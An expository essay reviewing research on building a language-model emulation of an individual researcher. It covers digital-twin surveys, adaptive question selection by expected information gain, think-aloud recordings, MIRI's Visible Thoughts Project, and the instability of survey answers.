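*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) tested whether a program built on a language model could reconstruct the description of a database table by talking to employees who each knew part of it. The program recovered 94.9% of the information, often without reaching the employee it had come from. But the companies were simulated, and the employees held facts that fit easily into a sentence, which are much easier to track down than habits people haven't noticed in themselves.

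Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a language model could infer how expert mathematics tutors think. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and condensed the answers into three steps. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a pupil makes a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to work out how the experts think. GPT-4o then replied to 122 new mistakes using either the steps it had inferred or those from the interviews. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and sounding human.

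Replies based on the inferred steps scored about a quarter of a point higher than replies based on the interviews. In a second experiment, people who had never tutored mathematics wrote the replies themselves, and the inferred steps again helped more, by about half a point. Nearly all of the clear benefit was in how caring the replies were. The experts evidently encouraged pupils routinely, but the interview steps included it only as one option among many.

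GPT-4o also wrote a set of steps without seeing any conversations, and these did about as well as the steps from interviews with the four experts, so the interviews added nothing measurable to what the model could already supply. The Nottingham result was similar, but the comparison there was with people who knew nothing about the subject.

The study measured the quality of the replies, not how closely they resembled any tutor's. Replies based on the inferred steps scored about two thirds of a point above the experts' own, which is a good result for a pupil but means the model was not answering as the experts had. The steps also came from several tutors' pooled replies, so anything peculiar to one tutor would tend to be lost.

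Neither study measured fidelity to a particular expert, let alone a particular researcher. The tutoring experiment could be adapted to do so by having GPT-4o infer a separate set of steps from each tutor's replies, then testing whether those steps predict that tutor's next reply better than a colleague's steps do.

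## How many questions to ask, and which

Card sorts and decision interviews cover a few topics in depth, while a questionnaire can cover hundreds. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey behind many of the digital twins discussed so far. People answered 500 questions in about two hours, or about one every 15 seconds. Isabella, the AI interviewer, asked about 180 in the same time. Park and colleagues found that survey answers predicted people about as accurately as interviews did.

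A questionnaire also lets the interviewer compare Pelc's answers with other people's, because everyone answers the same questions, unlike in an interview. If her colleagues fill it in first, the interviewer can see where she differs from them and spend the interview on those topics.

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, tested how much a fixed questionnaire adds to basic facts about a person. They simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain from a European survey on ageing, once from seven demographic facts and once from about 175 survey answers. On questions of opinion, the demographic simulations clustered near the population average. On questions about finance, they gave more correct answers than the real people and chose "don't know" less often. The survey answers reduced both problems but didn't remove them. Pelc's questionnaire should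 therefore let her say that she has no view, since most researchers don't have confident opinions on everything and her emulation shouldn't either.

### What 500 answers were worth

Toubia and colleagues recruited Americans online in January 2025. Of the 2,509 who completed the first session, 2,058 completed all four and were paid \$37 each. The questionnaire had 279 questions about personality, 85 that tested reasoning and knowledge, 34 about economic preferences and 14 about demographics. The other 88 were classic experiments on biases in judgment, and choices about buying products. The researchers kept these 88 back as the test and repeated them in the last session.

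The twins scored 71.7% on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Random guessing scored 59.2%, and people answering the same questions again scored 81.7%, so the twins reached 88% of retest accuracy. The average human answer later beat the twins' result.

Part of the trouble may be that most of the questions measured general traits, while the test measured particular judgments. In one test question, people could take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of them refused it, but only 4% of the twins did. In a guessing task, the twins always chose the best strategy, while only about 30% of people did. Such a questionnaire would measure Pelc's thrift and her need for certainty in detail, but give her emulation no direct evidence of what she thinks of compute limits.

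### Where more answers stop helping

In *Synthetic Personalities*, the German panel study, the researchers added people's answers in batches and measured the gain from each. They started with the questions that separated people most, using a measure called normalised entropy:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible answers and $p_i$ is the share of people who give answer $i$. A question scores 1 if people choose every option equally often and 0 if they all choose the same one. A yes-or-no question to which 99% of people say yes scores 0.08.

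The table averages the results over twelve set-ups, which combined three models with different ways of prompting them.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 38 demographic facts | 0.687 | 0.289 |
| The same plus 182 answers | 0.686 | 0.335 |
| The same plus 364 answers | 0.712 | 0.421 |
| The same plus 546 answers | 0.728 | 0.501 |
| The same plus 728 answers | 0.739 | 0.507 |

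Most of the gain came from the second and third batches. The last 182 answers added only 0.010 to accuracy and 0.006 to correlation. When the researchers added questions in random order instead of putting the least distinctive ones last, the results were statistically indistinguishable at every stage, so the ordering doesn't seem to explain the small final gain.

Starting with the questions that divide people most was no better than choosing questions at random. A question can divide people without helping to predict anything else about them. For example, whether someone rents or owns their home splits Germans into two large groups, but it is probably a poor predictor of how well they sleep. The researchers suggest that choosing questions by their relevance to the one being predicted might work better, but they didn't test this.

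Extra answers helped most where the model's default answer was wrong. The researchers divided the test questions into thirds by how accurately one model answered them with no information about the person. Giving that model the full record instead of only demographics raised its accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third and 2.2 points on the easiest. This is encouraging because an emulation is most useful on the hardest third.

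The format of the answers matters too. In the German study, every model did better when given the full record as the original questions and answers than as a written summary, by up to 9.8 points. The summaries lost detail. For example, one person gave the lowest of six ratings to a statement about getting annoyed when others take their attention away, but the summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed. In Toubia and colleagues' tests, using a summary instead of the answers lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 68.0%, and supplying both was no better.

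Ye and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their three-part profiles, which sorted each person's answers into background, decision procedure and values, beat the raw record by 1.27 points with one small model and 1.19 with another. The profiles also beat unsorted ones of the same length, by 1.05 points with the first model and 0.57 with the second, though the 0.57-point lead could have been chance. Letting the profile writer speculate further beyond the answers made no detectable difference.

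As with the values profile alone, the gains came mostly from questions about prices, which made up a third of the scored answers. When Ye and colleagues weighted all 17 tasks equally, only one overall advantage remained statistically significant. Pelc's emulation should therefore start with her exact ratings, and a profile should replace them only if it does better on held-back questions.

### Choosing a question for what it predicts

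Neither a fixed order nor a random one takes account of what the respondent has already said. *Adaptive querying* does, by calculating after each answer which question would be most useful next. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, describe a version that works like this:

1. Draw up a set of possible types of respondent, with a probability for each.
2. Estimate how likely each type is to give each answer to each question.
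3. Ask a question. Multiply each type's probability by the chance that this type would have given the answer received, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is a Bayesian update.
4. For every remaining question, calculate how much its answer would reduce uncertainty about the *target*, which is whatever the interviewer wants to predict. Ask the question with the largest expected reduction.
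5. Repeat until the questions run out or the respondent's time does.

Uncertainty has a unit, the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. If $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about a target $Z$, the *expected information gain* from question $x$ is

$$\text{gain}(x) = H(Z) - \sum_k P(x = k)\,H(Z \mid x = k)$$

This is the uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty that would remain after hearing the answer.

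Suppose Pelc's field contains two equally common types of researcher: interventionists, who mostly want governments to control AI development, and sceptics, who mostly don't. The goal is to predict whether she supports a compute limit, which 80% of interventionists and 20% of sceptics support. Assume the interviewer can't ask her about it directly, because it represents the many things users will ask that nobody thought to ask her. The interviewer has time for one of two questions. Question A is whether large training runs should need a government licence, and question B is whether AI conferences should accept fewer papers.

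| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an interventionist says yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a sceptic says yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected information about her type | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Expected information about the target | 0.17 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Forecast for the target after a yes | 0.74 | 0.56 |

At first each type has a probability of 0.5, so there is one bit of uncertainty about Pelc's type. If she says yes to A, the probability that she is an interventionist becomes

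$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

A yes leaves a 90% chance that she is one type and a 10% chance that she is the other, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A no would leave the same amount, so the question provides 0.53 bits of information. A yes also raises the forecast probability that she supports a compute limit from 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a yes to B raises it only to 0.56.

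In this example, the question that reveals more about Pelc's type is also better for predicting the target. That isn't always so. Suppose both types also split evenly into people who trust experiments on small models and people who don't, and that this has no bearing on their views about compute limits. There are now four types and two new questions:

- Question C asks whether findings from small models usually hold in large ones. Those who trust small models say yes with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.1.
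- Question D asks whether companies should have to report large training runs. Interventionists say yes with probability 0.8, and sceptics with probability 0.2.

Question D would help more than C to forecast the compute limit, although C yields more information about what type of researcher Pelc is (0.53 bits, compared with 0.28 for D). Her answer to D would move the forecast from 0.50 to 0.68 or 0.32, while any answer to C would leave it at 0.50. Interviews about people's character had the same weakness as C, since they revealed personality but didn't help to predict decisions.

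The targets for an emulation should therefore be a sample of the questions users are likely to ask. The calculation can handle several targets at once by adding up the uncertainty about each.

### How adaptive choice performed

Wang and Wu's version needs a set of types, and Wang, Wu and Zeevi used the 2,058 people in Twin-2K-500. From each person's record, GPT-5-mini estimated how likely someone like them would be to choose each of four answers to 91 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The researchers then tested the method on 17,692 people who had actually taken that survey. They picked five questions at random as targets, leaving 86 to ask.

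The table gives the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the method assigned to a person's real answer. Lower is better, and a method that spread the probability evenly over four answers would score 1.386. The questions on the fixed list are the same for everyone and were chosen in advance using a similar calculation.

| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 86 |
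|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Fixed list | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Random | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Choosing questions adaptively worked best with five or ten questions, but the fixed list did better with 15. The best result in the table came from a fixed list of 20 questions, and asking all 86 gave worse predictions. The differences are small. A loss of 1.019 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.36 for the real answer, and a loss of 0.977 corresponds to 0.38.

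With simulated people who did belong to the 2,058 types, adaptive choice beat the fixed list at every length short of the full 86 questions, and more questions kept helping. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the different result with real people to the mismatch between those people and the types. A few early answers can point to the wrong types, and the method then chooses later questions based on that mistake. The fixed list doesn't depend on early answers. This explanation fits the results, but there were only five targets, and the exact crossover point might differ for another set.

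The method did much worse when the researchers gave each type one definite answer with a little random noise, instead of using GPT-5-mini's estimated probabilities. After ten adaptive questions with 10% noise, the loss was 1.329, close to the loss for an even guess. Overconfident types make the method settle on one type too early. If Pelc's interviewer draws up types of researcher, none of them should be certain to give any particular answer.

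*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous map of people's values instead of a list of types. A neural network learned the map from 3,956 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey. It gives each new person a position on the map, described by 32 numbers, estimates how uncertain that position is, and updates both after every answer. As in the worked example, the program picks the question expected to give the most information about the target answers.

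The program also stops asking questions when the best remaining one is expected to give less than a set fraction of the information expected from the first. In the example with two types, once Pelc has said yes to question A, question B is expected to give only 0.002 bits about the compute limit, roughly 1% of what was expected from A, so almost any threshold would end the questionnaire there.

On the World Values Survey, the program stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions. Those answers kept 93.5% of the accuracy gain from knowing all of a person's answers. One question gave 43.5% of the gain, and two gave 70.1%. Standard adaptive testing, the method behind many computerised exams, kept 42.2% at best.

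The 1.65-point lead over standard adaptive testing implies that using a person's entire record raised accuracy by only about three points, so keeping 93.5% of that gain is less impressive than it sounds. The method did less well on PrimeX, a smaller survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, where it stopped after about 8 of 33 questions with 62.5% of the gain. That result was statistically no different from standard adaptive testing.

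In the German study, accuracy was still rising after several hundred questions, far more than eight. But those questions covered work, housing, health, income and much else, and many were about facts that depend little on anyone's values. A few well-chosen questions can place someone on the main lines along which people disagree, but they can't reveal many unrelated facts. For example, it might take three questions to establish Pelc's position on government control of AI, but 20 to establish her views on 20 separate research methods.

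### Questions that a language model writes

The questions so far came from an existing list, but there may be no good list for Pelc's specialty. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 write its own questions. The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for the person to judge. It then estimated how the person would respond to new examples.

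Other participants described their preferences in a short paragraph instead. GPT-4's questions led to better final predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. The yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the difference for the stolen bread might have been due to chance. For articles, the researchers also had people rate ready-made examples, and the model's questions worked better than those ratings. People found answering the questions no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less tiring.

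In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. The concrete example exposed an error in the written rule, much as questions about unusual cases do with experts.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might write better questions, but choosing among questions is a different skill. In a test with simulated food preferences, Xu and colleagues had a language model pick from 15 candidate questions by its own judgment and then predict the answers. The model achieved 26% of the available gain, compared with 85% for their program, though the two also made predictions differently.

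An interviewer could combine the approaches by having a model write many questions for Pelc and then calculating which to ask. Wang and colleagues' method suits this because it gets the answer probabilities from a language model, so it can evaluate questions that nobody has answered before. The model might write 50 pairs of competing grant proposals, and the calculation would pick the ten for which Pelc's answers would best predict her other funding choices.

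### A researcher who fits none of the types

The main objection to adaptive querying is that it can only sort people into types it already includes. Suppose Pelc supports licences for large training runs but opposes a compute limit, because she needs large models for her research. Neither interventionists nor sceptics usually hold this combination of views. After she says yes to the licence question, the method predicts with probability 0.74 that she supports a limit. If she says yes to another question that separates the two types equally well, the probability rises to 0.79. Each answer makes the wrong prediction more probable, and neither leads the method to ask about her research needs.

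Types describe patterns that many people share, so they may not capture much of the person-by-item signal, which is specific to one person and one question. Wang and colleagues warn that their method will predict poorly for groups underrepresented in the set of types, and that a language model's estimates for these groups may be stereotypes.

More relevant types would help. Nobody has the thousands of researchers' answers needed to learn a map like VISTA's, but 30 of Pelc's colleagues could fill in a questionnaire and each serve as a type. Wang and colleagues lost little accuracy when they merged their types into 50, so a small set may be enough to capture the main disagreements in a field. But each of those 50 types averaged several people's predicted answers, and a single colleague may be as unusual as Pelc.

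The interviewer can also check whether any type fits Pelc. If her answers would be rare even for the best-matching type, the interviewer should put little trust in that type's predictions about her. Xu and colleagues suggest using a similar measure to identify people with unusual profiles and ask them more questions, but they haven't tested this. Asking a few fixed questions on separate topics, regardless of her earlier answers, would give her more chances to contradict her supposed type. When she does, the interviewer should set the calculation aside and ask her why.

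## Recording a researcher reasoning aloud

If an interviewer asks Pelc why she supports licences but opposes a compute limit, she may work out a reason only because someone asked. The *think-aloud* method avoids this by recording her reasoning while she works.

### What the person says, and what nobody can say

A session with Pelc might go like this:

1. The interviewer gives her a real task, such as deciding whether to fund a proposal she hasn't seen.
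2. The interviewer tells her to say everything that goes through her mind, without explaining or tidying it.
3. She practises on something easy.
4. If she falls silent, the interviewer reminds her to keep talking and says nothing else.
5. The interviewer saves all questions until she has finished.

The theory behind these rules comes from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They proposed that people thinking aloud report what they are attending to at that moment, which they hold in short-term memory. They divided what people say into three levels:

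- At level 1, the person speaks a thought that was already in words.
- At level 2, they put something else into words, such as a mental picture of a graph.
- At level 3, they do extra work before speaking. They may have to pick out one kind of thought, as when drivers report every hazard they see, or work out the reason for something they did.

According to the theory, speaking changes a person's thinking only if the instructions make them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored. Levels 1 and 2 don't require that, but asking for reasons often does, so the interviewer shouldn't interrupt Pelc to ask why she skipped a page.

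The theory also implies that a recording will miss some thinking. For example, hardly anyone can say how they retrieved their mother's maiden name. Ericsson and Simon point out that automatic habits also leave few steps to report. Pelc should therefore report more when thinking through a difficult or unusual proposal than a routine one.

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, tested whether talking interferes with problem solving. They had 640 people think aloud while trying to make 24 from four numbers using simple arithmetic, and another 60 do the same puzzles without instructions to talk. The talkers took about 6% longer and solved 49% of the puzzles, compared with 53% for the others, a difference that could be chance. The same puzzles were hard for both groups, so talking doesn't seem to have changed how people approached them. However, the researchers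 discarded about a fifth of the recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the puzzle.

### Reasons people give afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) makes the best-known case against trusting people's explanations. In one experiment it reviews, people wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had freely chosen to, and their opinions moved towards the essay. But when the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one. People who hadn't gone through this remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

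Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, a popular account of the research, shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by consulting a general theory of what would plausibly cause a judgment like it, not by observing what actually caused it. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. An onlooker with the same theory would do about as well, and so would a language model, which could have written many of Pelc's explanations without her.

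Ericsson and Simon replied that the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to, which forced them to guess. Experimenters also tended to ask how someone had done a whole series of tasks, though the person could remember few of them in detail. Ericsson and Simon gave more weight to specific reports. Someone who says they broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing, but if they immediately name the goals and their other behaviour fits, they probably remember having them.

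This is a good defence of thinking aloud, but if the shoppers never noticed that position affected them, they wouldn't have mentioned it while thinking aloud either. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that people who take the stocking study to show that introspection is untrustworthy mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. Even so, Pelc could think aloud with complete honesty and still leave out something that swayed her. To find such influences, the interviewer would have to vary the circumstances, for example by giving her similar proposals in a different order.

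### A verdict and the thinking before it

Suppose Pelc rejects a proposal and writes to the funder, "The applicants have not shown that their findings will hold in large models." Here is an invented recording of her reading the proposal.

| What Pelc says | What it adds to the written verdict |
|---|---|
| "Three hundred thousand. Okay, whatever." | She sees the cost and doesn't use it. |
| "Where do they change something... page four. They switch the part off and the behaviour goes. Fine." | She looks for this test before reading the argument. |
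| "But switching it off could break anything. Do they say what *shouldn't* break? No. Hm. No." | She wants a prediction about what will stay the same. She is already leaning towards rejection. |
| "And it's all small models. Oh, there's a big one in year two." | The reason she later gives the funder comes second. |
| "If they did the big one first I'd probably... no, I'd still want the other thing." | Fixing the problem in her letter would not change her mind. |
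| "It's a bit like that Leeds project." | She has made a comparison that she doesn't explain. |

An emulation with only the letter would advise the applicants to add a large model earlier, and Pelc would reject them again. With the transcript, it could tell them to predict what the alteration will leave unchanged. This standard is much more specific than her published view that researchers should alter part of a network and see the predicted effect.

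The transcript doesn't prove that the missing prediction caused the rejection, since she may have disliked the proposal from the first page. But she mentioned the missing prediction before anyone asked her for a reason, and the interviewer can test whether it mattered by showing her a version that includes it. The interviewer can also ask about the Leeds project once she has finished, while she still remembers what she had in mind.

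### HugAgent: beliefs and changes of mind

Pelc's recording is useful for judging a similar proposal. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether what people say on one subject helps a model predict their views on another. The topics were healthcare, surveillance cameras, and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). More than 120 members of the public took part, and the researchers kept 54 after quality checks.

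Participants first filled in a questionnaire, rating their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then reported how their opinion would change under different circumstances, for example if the authorities kept camera footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem.

A chatbot then interviewed them, collecting 8 to 20 answers. It kept a map of what each person thought influenced what, and used the map to choose its follow-up questions. From this material, language models attempted two tasks:

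- **Inferring beliefs.** The model said whether the person thought a factor would raise or lower support for a policy. For example, would more reliable technology make people favour cameras? There were 356 of these questions.
- **Predicting changes.** The model predicted the person's ratings under the new circumstances. There were 1,386 of these, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on the shorter scale or two on the longer one.

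Li and colleagues call the interviews think-aloud, but the chatbot asked people about the causes of their opinions. Ericsson and Simon would classify much of that as level 3 verbalization. The study also had no comparison group that gave opinions without reasoning aloud, so it can't show what the reasoning contributed.

These are the percentages that GPT-4o got right, with two benchmarks below them:

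| Information given to GPT-4o | Beliefs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Another person's answers on the same topic | 54.5 | 39.3 |
| The person's own answers on another topic | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| The person's own answers on the same topic | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| *Majority baseline* | 65.8 | 58.2 |
| *Retest consistency* | 84.8 | 85.7 |

The retest figures are rough. Eighteen people answered again after two weeks, and the researchers used 13 of them.

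Given the person's own answers on the right topic, GPT-4o closed 47% of the gap between the majority baseline and retest consistency on beliefs, but only 18% on changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on changes, with 68.6% accuracy, closing 38% of the gap. Accuracy slightly understates the models' performance on changes, since their average error was about half that of the majority baseline.

The typical mistake in predicting opinion changes was to predict no change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly judged whether an opinion would change only 49% of the time. When it did detect a change, it usually got the direction right. An emulation that made this mistake would keep defending Pelc's published view after a new result that would have made her drop it.

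### Swapping topics and swapping people

When the interview answers were about another topic, GPT-4o's score fell from 74.7% to 58.6% on beliefs and from 63.1% to 44.6% on changes. Both of the lower scores are below the majority baseline. Compared with demographic details alone, adding the interview about another topic barely raised the score on beliefs and raised it by about five points on changes.

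The results behind this average differed widely between topics. Compared with demographic details alone, answers about surveillance raised accuracy on zoning beliefs by about 12 points. Answers about healthcare lowered accuracy on surveillance by about 8 points, and answers about zoning lowered accuracy on healthcare by about 4. Cameras and zoning both affect people's neighbourhoods, which might explain the first result. But each topic had fewer than 130 belief questions, so the differences may not be reliable.

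Li and colleagues also gave the model one person's answers and asked it to predict somebody else's on the same topic. GPT-4o scored 54.5% on beliefs and 39.3% on changes, slightly worse than with no interview. The right interview therefore helped because of what that particular person had said, rather than because it showed how people generally discuss cameras or zoning.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 60.4% on beliefs when given another person's answers on the right topic, but only 55.8% when given the right person's answers on another topic. GPT-4o did better with the right person, so it isn't clear whether the person or the topic matters more in general. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match questions to related remarks and don't learn a way of reasoning that they can apply to other topics. The results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit if people reason differently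 about healthcare than about cameras. The study doesn't measure how well a human reader could predict someone's answers on one topic from their answers on another.

Longer interviews didn't clearly improve accuracy. Across the models tested, accuracy on beliefs was 5.2 points higher with the full interview than with only the first five answers, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy on changes moved by less than a point.

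In a further test on surveillance, with 23 people and one model, the researchers replaced everything after the first seven answers with exchanges about the weather. Predictions of changes were about as good as before. When the researchers removed the first seven answers instead, the predictions were much worse. People had evidently said the most useful things early and mostly elaborated afterwards. So a second hour with Pelc on a proposal she has already judged may be less useful than ten minutes on a different one.

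### From public policy to research

The topic swap closely resembles asking an emulation about a silent topic. If researchers are like these participants, a recording of Pelc judging interpretability proposals will do little to help her emulation predict her opinion on compute limits. The earlier interview studies suggest the same, so it is safest to record her on the silent topic itself.

Transfer may still be better within research. Pelc may look for the same kind of prediction in every proposal, whether it concerns interpretability or the safety testing of finished models. Someone's views on healthcare and zoning needn't share anything like that. A fair way to test this would be to record researchers judging proposals in one area and predict their judgments in another, with the field's average judgment as the baseline.

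Results from three policy topics can't settle this. Opinions about cameras depend heavily on how much people value privacy or safety, and nobody had to notice a flaw in an experiment or follow a technical argument to its end. Li and colleagues list scientific reasoning among the subjects where results may differ. The models were also scored only on their answers, so a model could correctly predict that Pelc will reject a proposal, give reasons she would find silly, and still get full marks.

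### Recorded reasoning and the likeness of one person

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested thinking aloud more directly in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*. They used recordings of 72 people who talked while making 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote short programs meant to reproduce that person's choices. In one condition the model received only the choices, and in the other it also received what the person had said.

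The programs then predicted ten choices that the language model hadn't seen. The recordings improved the fit for 43 of the 72 people, and the average improvement was statistically clear. For 69% of people, the recordings also changed which kind of program fitted best. For example, the best fit might change from a program that compared two gambles directly to one that first combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble.

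So what people say while choosing can help predict their other choices, at least when the choices are very similar. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the search kept whichever programs did best on those ten choices, so the choices weren't a completely independent test, although this applied to both conditions. Unlike Li and colleagues, Xie and colleagues also didn't swap recordings between people, so some of the benefit might have come from having a recording of anyone talking about gambles.

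A model that reads transcripts of spoken reasoning may still be poor at producing it. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared what learners said while working through problems with what a language model predicted they would say next. The model's versions were too coherent, wordy and confident. Pelc's emulation might likewise turn "Hm. No." into three well-organised paragraphs. Her transcripts should go into the corpus with the hesitations left in, and nobody should ask a model to fill in the steps she skipped.

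### Records that researchers already make

Thinking aloud takes extra time. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has recorded himself working on a small problem, estimated that narrating his normal work would make it take 10–20% longer. People interested in automating alignment research have therefore suggested collecting other traces of how researchers work.

Edit histories are the easiest to collect. Google Docs already stores successive versions of a document, so Pelc could supply years of them without changing her habits. Given an unfinished draft, a model could learn to predict what she would add or delete next. The deletions may be the most informative part, because they contain arguments she considered and dropped. But a history doesn't show why she cut a paragraph. She may have stopped believing it or run out of space.

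Screen recordings and keystroke logs also capture what she looks up, which results she examines first, and which experiments she abandons before writing anything. They contain far more irrelevant material, and some people would find constant recording distracting or unpleasant. Like edit histories, they record what she does, so she can't misreport it, but somebody has to infer her reasons.

Conversations are probably the most useful of these records for topics Pelc's writing doesn't cover. Colleagues ask her about things she would never choose to write about, and they object when her answer is weak. But she is explaining herself to someone, so the reasons she gives may be as unreliable as any other explanation. Everyone in the meeting has to agree to be recorded. The transcript also has to label each speaker, or the emulation may present her colleagues' opinions as hers. Private meetings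 may include unpublished results that an emulation could repeat to its users.

Some conversations of this kind are already public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) introduced a series of relatively unedited chat logs in which Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and other researchers discuss risks from AI. The logs would be a natural addition to any participant's corpus.

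### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI also tried to pay for written thoughts on a large scale. In November 2021, it announced the Visible Thoughts Project (MIRI, 2021), which asked authors to write text adventures and record what they were thinking at each step. In these games, a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. The author would write down, for instance, that a character knows who is shouting but doesn't know why, and then write the character's line. MIRI wanted thoughts that helped produce the story, not explanations added later, a distinction close to Ericsson and Simon's.

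The aim was to make AI systems easier to understand. MIRI planned to train a language model on these stories so that it would write out its thoughts before each piece of text. People could then read the thoughts, change them, and see whether the story changed as expected. MIRI wasn't trying to imitate any particular author.

MIRI offered \$20,000 for each of the first ten stories and another \$1 million for a hundred more. Each story was to have about 1,000 steps, averaging 250 words of thoughts per step. MIRI estimated that one story would be 300,000 words long and take a skilled author two months, and that the full collection might take 20 years of authors' time.

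Writers produced some material, and MIRI published a successful partial example in January 2022. MIRI stopped recruiting new writers in October 2023, and its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing. MIRI had hoped to get a useful data set and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither happened. By then the field had changed, and data that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be worth having.

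A recording of Pelc would be less exposed to that problem. Newer models can learn to write out their reasoning from other sources, but they can't learn from those sources what she thinks about a proposal she has never discussed. Her recordings will still become outdated when she changes her mind. People can forget that they held a different opinion, as happened in the essay experiment, so each recording needs a date.

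## Planning the hours and testing on answers held back

An interviewer asks Pelc whether governments should impose a compute limit. She has never thought about it, and after a few seconds she says yes. She may not have held this view before the question, in which case the interviewer helped create the opinion that her emulation now has to match.

### Opinions that a question creates

Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected by chance. The least steady answers were about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing. Converse suspected that many people had never thought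 about this before the first interview and wouldn't again until the next. He thought people without an opinion picked an answer almost at random because the interviewer wanted one.

If everyone either had a fixed opinion or answered by coin toss, the 7 in 20 who switched would mean that 14 in 20 were tossing coins, because half the coin-tossers would give the same answer twice. Converse expected people who follow politics closely to be steadier. He estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would keep their positions, though he never asked them twice. Pelc's opinions are probably about as steady as a member of Congress's on interpretability and closer to the public's on compute limits.

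*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gave a kinder explanation, that most people have reasons on both sides of an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. One man in a study it cites couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work.

An earlier question can bring a reason to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist journalists to the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American journalists. A follow-up from Pelc's interviewer could have the same effect. If the interviewer suggests exempting models that outsiders may study, Pelc may well agree, and her emulation will treat the exemption as her idea.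 It's safer to let her run out of reasons before suggesting any.

Other political scientists replied that people do have stable attitudes, and that vague survey questions hide them. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) tested both explanations and concluded that neither accounts for most of the switching. They asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer, although nothing had happened to change their minds. Improving the wording of four questions from a national election survey made no statistically significant difference.

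Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in people themselves. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and gave them no other information. People then voted in four separate races with the same odds. The best strategy is to choose A every time, but 45% of people did not.

A random element is compatible with a clear preference. If Pelc would say yes with probability $p$ each time, the chance that two of her answers differ is

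$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This equals 23% when $p$ is about 0.87. So someone who leans strongly towards yes can contradict herself almost one time in four, and a single answer would misrepresent her 13% of the time.

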